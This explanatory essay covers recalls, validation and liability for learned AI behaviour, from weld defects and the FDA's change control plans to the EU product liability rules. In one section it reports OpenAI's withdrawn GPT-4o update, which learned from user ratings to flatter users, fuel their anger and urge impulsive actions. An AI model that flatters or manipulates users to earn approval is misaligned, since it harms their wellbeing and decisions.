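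Two Toyota recalls, neither linked to AI, show how much the size of a recall can vary. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V668* (2025) attributes incomplete welds in seat rails to a changed setting on a welding machine. That recall covered 54,631 Sienna hybrids, according to *Improperly welded second-row seat rails* (2025). In 2026 Toyota recalled four RAV4s over missing or weak welds on seat brackets. Kelley Blue Book's *Four 2025 Toyota RAV4 SUVs Recalled Over Seat Bracket Welds* reports that a mechanical problem had affected a welding robot during part of one shift. The Sienna problem may have lasted longer, but a maker can limit a recall to four cars only if it can match a few hours at one station to particular vehicles.

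Makers can date a change in inspection in the same way. After weak welds appeared in battery modules from Samsung SDI, a Korean battery maker, NHTSA's recall file recorded that on about October 20, 2021, the company Nex+ had introduced a camera system to screen a metal connector. Modules containing connectors made under the new system followed from about October 27. SupplyChainBrain's *Why Technology Won't Solve the Problem of Automotive Recalls* points out that without such records, a maker may have to recall far more units than necessary.

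### Validating a process that keeps changing

Makers can't check every item for some flaws, because the test ruins the item. To measure the strength of a weld you have to break it, and to test whether a vial is sterile you have to open it. Makers therefore rely on *process validation*, a documented demonstration that a process reliably produces good items. The FDA's 2011 guidance for drug makers divides it into three stages, in which the company designs the process, shows that it works at commercial scale, and then keeps checking that it remains under control.

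Test results from sample items apply to later items only if the process stays essentially the same. A factory that breaks 300 sample welds and finds none weak can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its welds are weak. If an adaptive controller then changes the current and speed, the factory has no test results for the new process.

The factory could validate a range of settings and prevent the controller from leaving it. Drug regulators already accept a version of this, called a *design space*. But testing the limits of each setting separately isn't enough, because a low current may be safe at low speed and dangerous at high speed. Five settings with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Statistical methods can reduce the number of tests, but they require assumptions about how the settings interact.

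If a controller can only choose settings within a safe range, it doesn't matter much whether it is frozen or keeps learning. An inspection model's weights have no such range, so the factory has to test each version of the model on parts whose condition it already knows.

*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a practical way to update *digital twins*, which are software models that use sensor data to stay up to date with a machine or process. An updated model runs alongside the current one and takes over decisions only after someone has validated it. The factory gets a model that adapts to changes in materials and equipment, and every model that affects a product has passed a test. A 3D printer that needs a new model several times during one build would require an automatic test, which the factory would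 also have to validate.

### Europe's draft rules for drug factories

The most specific rules on this problem are in PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a 2025 draft that would add AI to the European guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). PIC/S, an international association of drug inspectorates, consulted on the draft jointly with the European Commission. It covers models used in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, models that automatically keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The same applies to models that might give different outputs for identical inputs, including large language models.

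Under the draft, a frozen controller can still vary a machine's settings, and a company can still retrain a model. The company has to evaluate any change to the model, the system around it or the process, including changes to the physical objects that the model examines. It has to justify any decision not to retest. It also has to monitor performance and watch for drift in the inputs, for which the draft gives the example of a deteriorating light.

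Several of its testing rules would help with the brake discs if they applied to car parts. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company needs to know how good its human inspectors were. Where relevant, the company must also divide the test data into subgroups, such as types and severities of defects, which could reveal a problem that an average hides. If 40 of the 500 cracked discs had hairline cracks and the update caused 20 extra misses, all on those discs, the detection rate for hairline cracks would have fallen by 50 percentage points.

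The section on explanations is weaker. It recommends tools such as LIME and SHAP for checking that a model relies on sensible features, although Slack, Hilgard and colleagues had found a way to make both give misleading explanations. A factory has little reason to mislead itself, but a supplier might do so to hide a poor model, so a good explanation shouldn't replace testing the model on faulty items.

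Human reviewers can also miss a systematic error. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company whose AI tool rated the risk of production problems. The tool had learned from a site that makes sterile products, but a packaging site used it too. It never rated the packaging site's problems above medium risk, although some were high-risk. Quality staff approved every rating, and each looked reasonable on its own. Bhandari and the company found the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

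Annex 22 was still a draft on November 4, 2026. Its consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had said it expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027.

The ban on adaptive models may not remain in its present form. Consultation responses suggested support for allowing technologies such as generative AI, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, which announced a workshop held on June 30 and July 1. The agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models, how companies should validate them, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards. The ban seems sensible for critical uses until someone can show convincingly how to validate these models. One drawback is that a frozen inspection model can lose accuracy as conditions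 change, but the company can correct that with a tested update.

American guidance is less restrictive. IFPMA (2026), an international association of drug companies, reports that an FDA initiative called FRAME has made AI in drug manufacturing a priority. In a 2023 discussion paper under that initiative, the FDA recognized that continuously learning models could be hard to oversee and asked companies how they would handle such models. The FDA did not ban them in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in regulatory decisions. It proposed matching the evidence for a model to the risk of relying on it, and asked for plans to monitor and maintain the model in use.

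### The missing recall

No public recall appears to have been traced to a learned model that set process conditions or inspected parts. The closest known case is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V315* (2026), which covers 14,575 Tesla Model Y cars built between November 2024 and April 2026. About 45% of them lacked a required label with weight limits, without which owners might overload the car. Tesla found a car with no label during a routine audit at its Fremont factory on April 17, 2026, and then discovered that the automated vision tool meant to check for the label was "performing inconsistently".

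Tesla doesn't state in the filing whether the tool used a trained model. It also leaves the cause field empty and doesn't explain why the labels were missing, which the scanning tool could hardly have caused. Tesla builds far more than 14,575 Model Ys in 17 months, so it must have narrowed the list somehow, but it doesn't describe how. Tesla repaired the tool and added manual checks, which makes sense if people and the tool tend to miss different cars. According to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, nobody had published a test of continually learning inspection models on missing-component faults like this one.

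A learned model's role in a defect might not show in the records for several reasons. A recall report describes the flaw in the product. One such description is "insufficient welding power", the kind of cause that NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-005* gives for the Samsung SDI batteries. It would be accurate whether a technician or a model had chosen the power, and the maker can replace the part without investigating further. FDA slides on medical device recalls use categories such as "Process Control" and "Software Design (Manufacturing process)", which could include a learned model without identifying it. If an inspection model misses a crack, an investigator will usually name whatever cracked the part as the cause.

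Sometimes the maker doesn't know the cause. In a later recall of Samsung SDI batteries, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-007* states that the root cause in Ford's vehicles was still under investigation and that variations in battery production were suspected. Automotive Dive reports that Samsung had added X-ray inspection in November 2021, but that defective batteries may still have got through because the cells are so complex.

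There may also have been few such recalls. Many factories test samples after the model has made its decision, and the strictest industries avoid models that keep learning. The records don't show whether the problem is rare or unreported. NHTSA could make this easier to determine by asking on its recall form whether an automated system set the process or inspected the part, and which version was in use.

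## Planned changes and withdrawals in medical devices and chatbots

Under Europe's draft rules for drug factories, a company evaluates each change to a critical model as it makes the change. In the United States, medical device makers can get a change approved before they train the new model, through a *predetermined change control plan* that describes future changes and the tests each one must pass. Chatbot companies have no comparable system and decide for themselves when to replace a model and whether to withdraw a bad one.

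### Approval before the change exists

Most AI devices reach the US market through *510(k) clearance*, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application, which is a burden for a company that retrains its model twice a year. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorize planned changes together with the device.

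Under FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a maker's plan has to describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. If a change fits the description and the new model passes the tests, the maker can release the model without a new application.

The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance covers models that update themselves automatically and allows different versions at different sites. In one hypothetical example, a maker retrains its ventilator software for patients with a particular condition and installs the new model only at certain hospitals. After an accident, an investigator would need to know which model was running at the hospital where it happened.

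In another example, the maker of a patient monitor wants to reduce false alarms. The new model's sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, has to stay within a set margin of the original device's. This limits how far sensitivity can fall over several updates. Suppose the original detects 95% of emergencies, the margin is 2 percentage points, and each update lowers sensitivity by 1.5 points. If the maker compared each update only with the one before, five updates could all pass and sensitivity would fall to 87.5%. If the maker compared each update with the original, the second would fail because the total loss would be 3 points.

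### DeepHealth's mammogram software

On May 21, the FDA (2026) cleared a plan for BAC, a program from the American company DeepHealth. BAC looks for calcium deposits in breast arteries on screening mammograms. The deposits are associated with heart disease but aren't cancer. A doctor still reads every mammogram.

DeepHealth tested the program on exams from 37 US sites. On ordinary digital mammograms, it detected 96.0% of cases with deposits and correctly gave a negative result for 88.4% of cases without them. On tomosynthesis, which produces a layered image of the breast, the figures were 90.5% and 90.6%.

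The plan authorizes DeepHealth to support more mammography machines, including specific models from GE, Siemens and Fujifilm. It also authorizes new AI models that improve overall performance, represent particular groups of patients better, or correct a decline in performance over time.

Suppose DeepHealth wants to add the Fujifilm machine. It trains a new model and runs it through the tests used for the original clearance, with the same pass marks. If the model fails, DeepHealth can't release it under the plan. If it passes, DeepHealth freezes it, adds the machine and the new test results to the user manual, and releases the update.

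DeepHealth had to apply to the FDA again to add Siemens machines to its breast cancer software, Saige-Dx. The clearance letter of August 2025, reproduced in Innolitics' *Saige-Dx* (2025), mentions no plan for future changes. DeepHealth's *510(k) Summary* (2026) reports a test on 2,425 exams, 509 of them from Siemens machines. The same application added comparisons with a patient's earlier mammograms. A plan lets the maker skip the wait for the FDA, though it may not save much testing. It also means that nobody at the agency has to look at the results before patients depend on the new model.

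The pass marks are therefore important, but BAC's public summary states only that the program met them, not what they are, so an outside expert can't tell how much worse than the original an update could be and still pass.

The test data also provide limited evidence of how an update performs for particular groups. The patient's race was unknown for 87% of the ordinary mammograms, and only 14 of the 150 exams with deposits came from patients recorded as Black. Even if a new model detected the deposits in all 14, its true miss rate in that group could be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

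Repeated testing on the same exams would create another problem. If a model that isn't good enough has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a company tries 20 such models with independent luck each time, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The FDA asks makers how they will keep test data separate from training data, but makers also need fresh test data or a limit on the number of attempts.

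### When a change falls outside the plan

DeepHealth would need a new application to market BAC for predicting heart attacks, however accurate the predictions were. The FDA requires one whenever a departure from the plan is a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A device changed without the required application is legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can respond with measures such as seizure or an injunction.

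In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan lets the maker improve sensitivity and support more X-ray machines. The maker then uses the same images to train a model that detects collapsed lungs. The new model is just as sensitive as the old one, but the FDA would still require an application because the plan doesn't cover detecting collapsed lungs.

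A planned change can still fall outside the plan if the maker doesn't test it as the plan specified. In a second version of the ventilator example, the maker makes the planned change but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application. Without this requirement, a maker could choose a new standard after seeing the results and make almost any model pass.

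A plan doesn't replace the recall system. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report the correction to the FDA within 10 working days, even if a plan covered the new software. But a plan also lets the maker install improvements routinely, so a company could sincerely describe an update as an adjustment for drift when its old model had been missing disease in one group of patients. Robotaxi companies face the same ambiguity with their software releases.

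### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. A recall that covered several devices counted once for each device.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall, while the general figure comes from a study of devices from 2008 to 2017. Recalls still seem to come early in the survival analysis, which is better evidence because it accounts for how long each device has been on the market. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared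 with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

The stated causes reveal much less about learned behavior:

| Cause, according to the maker | Recalls |
|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

These categories describe what went wrong for the user. A diagnostic error could come from a gap in the training data, an ordinary programming mistake or a badly calibrated sensor. An "AI-enabled device" can be a large scanner with one trained feature, and a trained model is an unlikely cause of most physical and biochemical hazards. It is therefore impossible to tell from this study how many of the 182 recalls involved a learned defect.

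The study also leaves out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. Makers can remove a learned weakness with an update, so the count may miss many relevant cases.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. They suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too quickly. Another possibility is that large companies sell more complicated machines and have more staff looking for faults. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the study's numbers.

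A newer study supports the finding on validation. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices and found that recalls were more likely when information on supporting clinical studies was missing. Companies that test their devices on patients may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain part of this difference. The study also estimated that devices with reports of incorrect use had 3.3 times the recall rate of others, but the plausible range was 0.97 to 10.7, so there may be no effect. Neither result separates learned faults from other faults.

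### The flattering update to GPT-4o

ChatGPT has no recall database, but in April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind the chatbot, because the new version had learned to be too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem, for instance for users' mental health.

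OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward is

(1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

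where w is the weight on user ratings. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.2 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With w = 0.2, the honest answer earns 0.84 and the flattering one 0.66. With w = 0.5, they earn 0.60 and 0.75, so training now favors flattery. The balance tips at a weight of about 0.36, and an engineer who raised it from 0.3 to 0.4 might see nothing alarming in the change.

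OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The update did well on the standard evaluations, but none of those required for a release measured flattery. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had trained the model to earn, so a good result was close to guaranteed. Some expert testers reported that the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway and later said this was "the wrong call".

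The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

Several parts of a recall were present, and in some respects they worked better than they do for cars:

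| Part of a recall | April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Detection | About two days after the release finished |
| Scope | One update to one model |
| Remedy | New instructions, then the previous version |
| Legal duty | None mentioned in OpenAI's account |
| Outside check | None mentioned |
| Notice | No announcement of the update beforehand, public explanations after the withdrawal |

Restoring an old model is a more reliable repair than retraining because the company already knows how the old version behaves, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe. OpenAI's account includes no measurement of how flattering either version was, so outsiders can't judge how much the withdrawal reduced the flattery.

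The missing legal duty made little difference that week because OpenAI acted quickly without one. It would have mattered more if users had loved the flattering version and withdrawing it had cost the company money. American law offers little help in that situation. The federal statute on consumer product recalls covers an "article" for consumers, a word that fits physical goods better than online services. A court can treat a chatbot app as a product in a lawsuit, as one did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but a claim for damages doesn't by itself take a model out of use.

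OpenAI's public notice improved over time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called the company's first post "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, comparing it to a good engineering report on a service failure. The company admitted that it should have announced the update and promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

Neither kind of notice reaches a person who has already acted on a bad answer. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some of them may have made decisions that weekend because the model had agreed with them. Restoring the old version fixes only later conversations. For medical devices, the FDA's questions for a change control plan include whether the maker will rerun old patient data on the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. A chatbot company could do something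 similar for conversations about health, although many users would dislike the company searching their conversations.

### Corrective action in the European Union

EU law gives authorities more power to withdraw AI products, but the rules have different scopes and dates:

| Rule | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation, Article 9 | A maker of a dangerous consumer product must correct, withdraw or recall it, warn consumers and inform the authorities | December 13, 2024 |
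| AI Act, Article 79 | Authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall of an AI system that presents a risk and breaks the Act | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | August 2, 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 20 | A provider of a high-risk system that breaks the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | December 2, 2027, for Annex III uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI in Annex I products |

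The General Product Safety Regulation comes closest to an ordinary recall law. It covers consumer products where no more specific EU safety rule applies, and authorities assessing a product must consider its learning and predictive functions. A robot toy that learned to encourage dangerous stunts would plainly be covered. Whether a chatbot on a website is covered is less clear, because the regulation defines a product as an "item" and, unlike the new liability directive, doesn't mention software in that definition. OpenAI could argue, as it does in American courts, that ChatGPT is a service. A regulator could reply that the regulation's recitals mention risks to mental health from connected products, and that consumers face the same risk whether they use the model through a toy or a browser.

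The AI Act would probably not have required OpenAI to withdraw the flattering update even if it had been fully in force. A general chatbot is not usually high-risk, so Article 20 wouldn't apply. Article 79 applies only if a system breaches the Act, and unintended flattery doesn't clearly break any of its rules. The Act bans some manipulative AI, but only where the manipulation causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

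Article 93 applies to the model itself, and a provider that ignores the Commission's request can face a fine. But the Commission can use it only to enforce the duties on general-purpose models or to address serious concerns about systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of those models must also report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A personality change that makes millions of conversations slightly worse could continue for weeks without clearly triggering any of these provisions.

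### Approved limits as a test of liability

A change control plan contains limits on errors that the maker wrote down before any accident and a regulator reviewed. Courts in the low-sun case would badly want such limits. Lawmakers could make them the test of liability, so that a model would be defective if it exceeded them and acceptable otherwise.

Under this approach, an injured patient would not have to find a better set of weights. An expert could instead run the updated model on suitable scans and compare its error rate with the approved limit. The maker would know before releasing an update what a court would later expect, and insurers could measure the risk they were pricing.

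A limit written for approval can be a poor measure of safety. Innolitics' *a2z-Unified-Triage* (2025) describes a plan for changing software that flags urgent abdominal CT scans so that doctors read them sooner. The plan covers nine kinds of change, from more training data to new network components, and doesn't allow the model to learn in use. An update must have a sensitivity and specificity above 80% for each of the seven conditions the software detects, and meet a further accuracy requirement for five of them.

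At one of its settings, the original software detected 88 of 99 bowel obstructions, or 88.9%. Under the 80% pass mark alone, an update could miss almost 20% of obstructions instead of 11%, or nearly 900 more in every 10,000 patients with an obstruction. The summary states that a modified device must remain as safe and effective as the original, and the full plan may include stricter tests. But if the 80% figure became the legal standard, the maker could defend an update that was much worse than the software it replaced.

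An approved limit also usually applies to average performance over a test set, so it can hide poor performance in one group of patients. If exceeding the limit led automatically to liability, makers would have a reason to ask for looser limits.

In American courts, a device maker's protection from lawsuits depends on which kind of FDA review the device passed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed design claims over a pacemaker with 510(k) clearance, partly because 510(k) review focuses on equivalence to an existing device rather than safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it blocked state-law claims over a device that had passed the much stricter premarket approval process, except where a claim enforces the same duties as federal law. DeepHealth and a2z have only 510(k) clearance, so their plans are unlikely to protect them from lawsuits. A maker with full premarket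 approval could argue that its plan protects it, as long as it followed the plan.

The EU's liability directive excuses a maker if compliance with legal requirements caused the defect. This defense shouldn't protect the weaker bowel obstruction model, because a regulator that permits 80% sensitivity doesn't require it. Under the AI Act, a planned change to a high-risk learning system doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider described it in its original assessment. The liability directive generally follows such safety rules, so the change probably wouldn't restart the ten-year period for claims.

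If a maker releases a model that fails its own approved test, and the failure involves the kind of error that hurt the patient, a court should normally find a defect. Passing should count as evidence in the maker's favor, but the court should weigh it against the original model's performance and the results for patients like the claimant. Regulators could reduce the incentive to ask for lenient pass marks by tying each one to the original device's results, as in the FDA's patient monitor example, and by publishing it.

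Chatbots have no approved limits to use in this way. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged flattery before the April update, so a claimant could argue that the model departed from its intended design. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines itself, and its launch tests set no limit on how often the model could flatter a user.

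## Who pays when several parties shaped the behavior

OpenAI trained, tested and released its flattering model itself, so it was clear which company had caused the problem. Many other products come from a chain of companies, each of which may have changed how the product behaves. After an injury, somebody has to compensate the victim, and the companies then have to divide the cost. The EU's liability directive has detailed rules on compensation but leaves the division of the cost mostly to national law and contracts.

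### A delivery robot from four firms

Suppose a pharmacy chain in Munich buys delivery robots in 2028. An American company trained the base model, which recognizes objects and plans movements. A German company with 30 employees wrote the sensor software. A South Korean company built the robots, gave the model its final training for sidewalks, and sells the robots under its own name. A fleet operator in Berlin plans the routes and supervises the robots remotely. The pharmacy chain then retrains the model on recordings of its fastest deliveries without asking the robot maker.

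One wet evening a robot swerves off the sidewalk and knocks down a cyclist who is riding without lights. Her losses come to €200,000, including a €40,000 hospital bill, lost earnings, a broken bicycle, and pain and suffering.

### Whom the cyclist can sue

Under Article 8 of the European Union's directive, the robot maker is liable for the whole robot, including the components it built in. The model company and the sensor company are each liable too if its own component was defective and made the robot defective.

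Because the robot maker is outside the EU, the cyclist can also sue the importer or the maker's authorized representative in the EU. A warehouse company that stores and ships the robots is liable only if there is no importer or authorized representative. If she can't identify any of these companies, she can ask the dealer that sold the robot to name one or its own supplier. A dealer that doesn't answer within a month becomes liable.

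The pharmacy chain counts as a manufacturer if its retraining was a substantial modification outside the robot maker's control. If the robot maker had offered customers a tool for such retraining, it would probably have consented to the change and would be responsible for it. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a change merely by making it technically possible.

A company that modifies a product is not liable if it proves that the defect is related to a part its modification did not affect. A company that replaced a robot's wheels would have a good defense if the camera later failed. The defense is harder to prove after retraining, which may also have changed how the robot acts at a curb. The pharmacy chain would need tests showing that the robot left the sidewalk just as often before the retraining.

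The directive doesn't make a company liable merely for operating a product. The fleet operator could be liable as a component maker if the robot can't work without its remote service and the robot maker authorized that service. The operator might also count as a manufacturer if it puts its own brand on the robots. In *Fennia v Philips* (2022), a case under the old directive about a coffee machine that caused a fire, the Court of Justice held that a company can be liable as the producer if it let the real maker use its trademark. If the operator is neither a component maker nor a manufacturer, the cyclist has to sue it under national law, where she would often have to prove carelessness.

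### How the companies divide the bill

Under Article 12, companies that are liable for the same damage are liable *jointly and severally*, so the cyclist can collect the full amount from any one of them. A solvent company with an office in the EU would be a sensible choice.

Article 13 lets a court reduce her compensation for her own fault. If the court finds her 20% at fault for her missing lights, she is owed €160,000. The court can't reduce it further on the ground that a third party, such as a hacker or a careless remote supervisor, also contributed. Her health insurer paid the hospital bill and can claim €32,000 of the €160,000 in her place, which leaves €128,000 for her.

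The company that paid can then claim contributions from the others. Under the German government's bill, each company's share depends on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. Suppose a court blames the robot maker's final training for 40%, the sensor software and the pharmacy chain's retraining for 20% each, and the base model for 10%. The operator is liable for the remaining 10% under ordinary negligence law because its supervisor ignored an alarm.

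| Company | Normal division | Small-firm waiver | Waiver, and the pharmacy chain is insolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | €64,000 | €96,000 | €120,000 |
| Sensor company | €32,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Pharmacy chain | €32,000 | €32,000 | €0 |
| Model company | €16,000 | €16,000 | €20,000 |
| Operator | €16,000 | €16,000 | €20,000 |

Under Article 12(2) of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product can agree by contract not to reclaim compensation from that company, if the software company was a small enterprise when it released the component. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets, counting partner and linked companies. The rule is meant to support innovation by small software firms, according to recital 54.

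In the last column, the other companies pay the pharmacy chain's €32,000 in proportion to their own shares, as German law provides. The robot maker also pays the sensor company's part of that shortfall, assuming the waiver covers it.

The waiver only partly protects the sensor company. It doesn't bind the cyclist, who can still sue the sensor company for the full €160,000. The sensor company could then recover €128,000 from the others but would bear its own €32,000 share. The rule also mentions only claims by the manufacturer that built in the software, so the model company could apparently still demand a contribution from the sensor company if it had paid the cyclist. A small supplier should therefore also ask the robot maker for an *indemnity*, a promise to reimburse whatever the supplier has to pay.

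### Why tracing fault is harder than paying the victim

The cyclist has to show only that the robot was defective and caused her injury, and a presumption may help her. A company that wants to recover the compensation it paid has to show whose work made the robot defective. The directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions help people who claim compensation for damage, while Article 14 leaves claims between companies to national law. The robot maker therefore probably can't use the disclosure and presumption rules against the model company.

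Even with all the evidence, the companies may have no single correct way to divide the blame. Suppose an expert simulates the accident 1,000 times with small variations and then repeats the test with better components:

| Robot tested | Collisions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| As it was on the day | 500 |
| With better sensor software | 100 |
| With better final training | 200 |
| With both | 50 |

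Both changes together prevent 450 collisions. If the expert makes the sensor change first, it prevents 400 and the training change prevents another 50. If the training change comes first, it prevents 300 and the sensor change prevents another 150. The sensor company and the robot maker owe €96,000 between them. If they split it in proportion to the collisions each change prevents, the sensor company owes €85,333 when the sensor change comes first and €32,000 when it comes second.

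Averaging over the possible orders gives €58,667. This method, known in game theory as the *Shapley value*, treats the two companies evenhandedly, but no rule requires a German court to use it. The result also depends on what counts as "better" software. The sensor company could object that the expert compared its product with one that costs ten times as much.

The base model is even harder to assess, because the robot maker and the pharmacy chain both changed it. The model company could use a defense for component makers, which applies if the defect is due to the design of the finished product or to the manufacturer's instructions. It would argue that its model was sound and that the robot maker trained it badly. An expert could test this claim by repeating the final training on a different base model, but that might easily cost more than the €16,000 at stake.

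The evidence is also split among the parties. The model company has the original training data, the operator has the logs, and the pharmacy chain has its recordings of fast deliveries. Each has a reason to volunteer only evidence that suggests another party is at fault.

### What contracts can settle

The companies can agree on how to split liability before anyone is hurt. A contract might require the sensor software to detect at least 99.9% of curbs in an agreed set of wet scenes. After an accident, an expert could run that test instead of simulating every combination of components. The contract could also require each company to keep old versions and announce updates, because otherwise nobody can reconstruct the robot as it was when it hit the cyclist.

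Contracts can also shift costs away from the company responsible. If the model company's terms limit its liability to €5,000, the robot maker has to absorb the other €11,000 of the model company's share. That may be reasonable if the model company charges a few euros per robot and has no control over where the robots drive, but it also gives the model company less reason to prevent mistakes. None of these terms affects the cyclist, because Article 15 forbids contracts that limit liability toward the injured person.

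*AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, recommends reviewing contracts and extending insurance. Component makers have particular reason to do so, because the Bundesrat (2026), Germany's upper house, singled them out when it discussed the law's financial burden in its opinion on the German bill.

### What insurers can cover

The directive doesn't require companies to have insurance. Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* reports that an aide to Axel Voss, the center-right lawmaker who led the European Parliament's work on AI liability, cited a European Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU are already insured. That figure doesn't show whether the policies cover harm from learned behavior.

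The best insurance data on such harm come from cars. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (2024), Di Lillo and colleagues from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo had 2 claims for bodily injury, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the true rate was probably at least 75% lower than for human drivers. Waymo helped write the study, and the result applies to a company that controls its own software, cars and operations. No comparable public record exists for delivery robots assembled from several firms' models.

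An insurer needs more than a low average number of claims, because robots with the same model can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a €160,000 injury in a year. If the accidents are independent, it can expect about 10 claims a year, or €1.6 million, and will almost never have more than 20. Now suppose the robots normally injure nobody, but each year has a 1% chance of a bad software release that injures 1,000 people. The average is still 10 claims a year, but a year with a bad release costs €160 million.

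Insurers can limit this risk by capping total payments, or by treating all claims from one defect as a single event with one limit. They can also exclude claims involving AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These terms protect the insurer but may leave the robot maker unable to pay when many people need compensation at once.

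If the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist, Article 8(5) lets member states compensate the victims from a fund, preferably one not financed with public money. The Commission must report on the availability of product liability insurance by December 9, 2030.

### Losses the product directive leaves out

The cyclist can claim for lost earnings because they result from her injury. But the directive does not cover financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination on their own, so a café could not claim for lost sales if the robot blocked its door for a day. The pharmacy chain could not claim for a wrecked robot either, because only natural persons can claim.

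Financial loss is a growing problem with AI agents that handle money. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A customer whose agent sends €10,000 to the wrong account can't recover the money under the directive, even if the agent was defective, but contract law or national negligence law may help.

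### Restoring the AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied to claims based on fault. If the cyclist proved that the operator had carelessly broken a duty meant to prevent such accidents, and that the breach had probably influenced what the robot did, a court could have presumed the causal link. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Unlike the product directive, the proposal covered claims by companies and any kind of loss that national law compensates.

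The European Commission announced the withdrawal of its proposed AI liability directive in early 2025 and completed it that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Two months later, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the withdrawal in court (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*). In a debate on October 22, 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "a big reluctance" among national governments (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

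Socialists and Greens want the withdrawn rules back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a mistake in the S&D Group's *S&Ds on AI governance*. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak argued that AI companies should have to pay, as a manufacturer does when its phone charger explodes. But the product directive already treats makers of AI systems and chargers alike when a defect injures someone.

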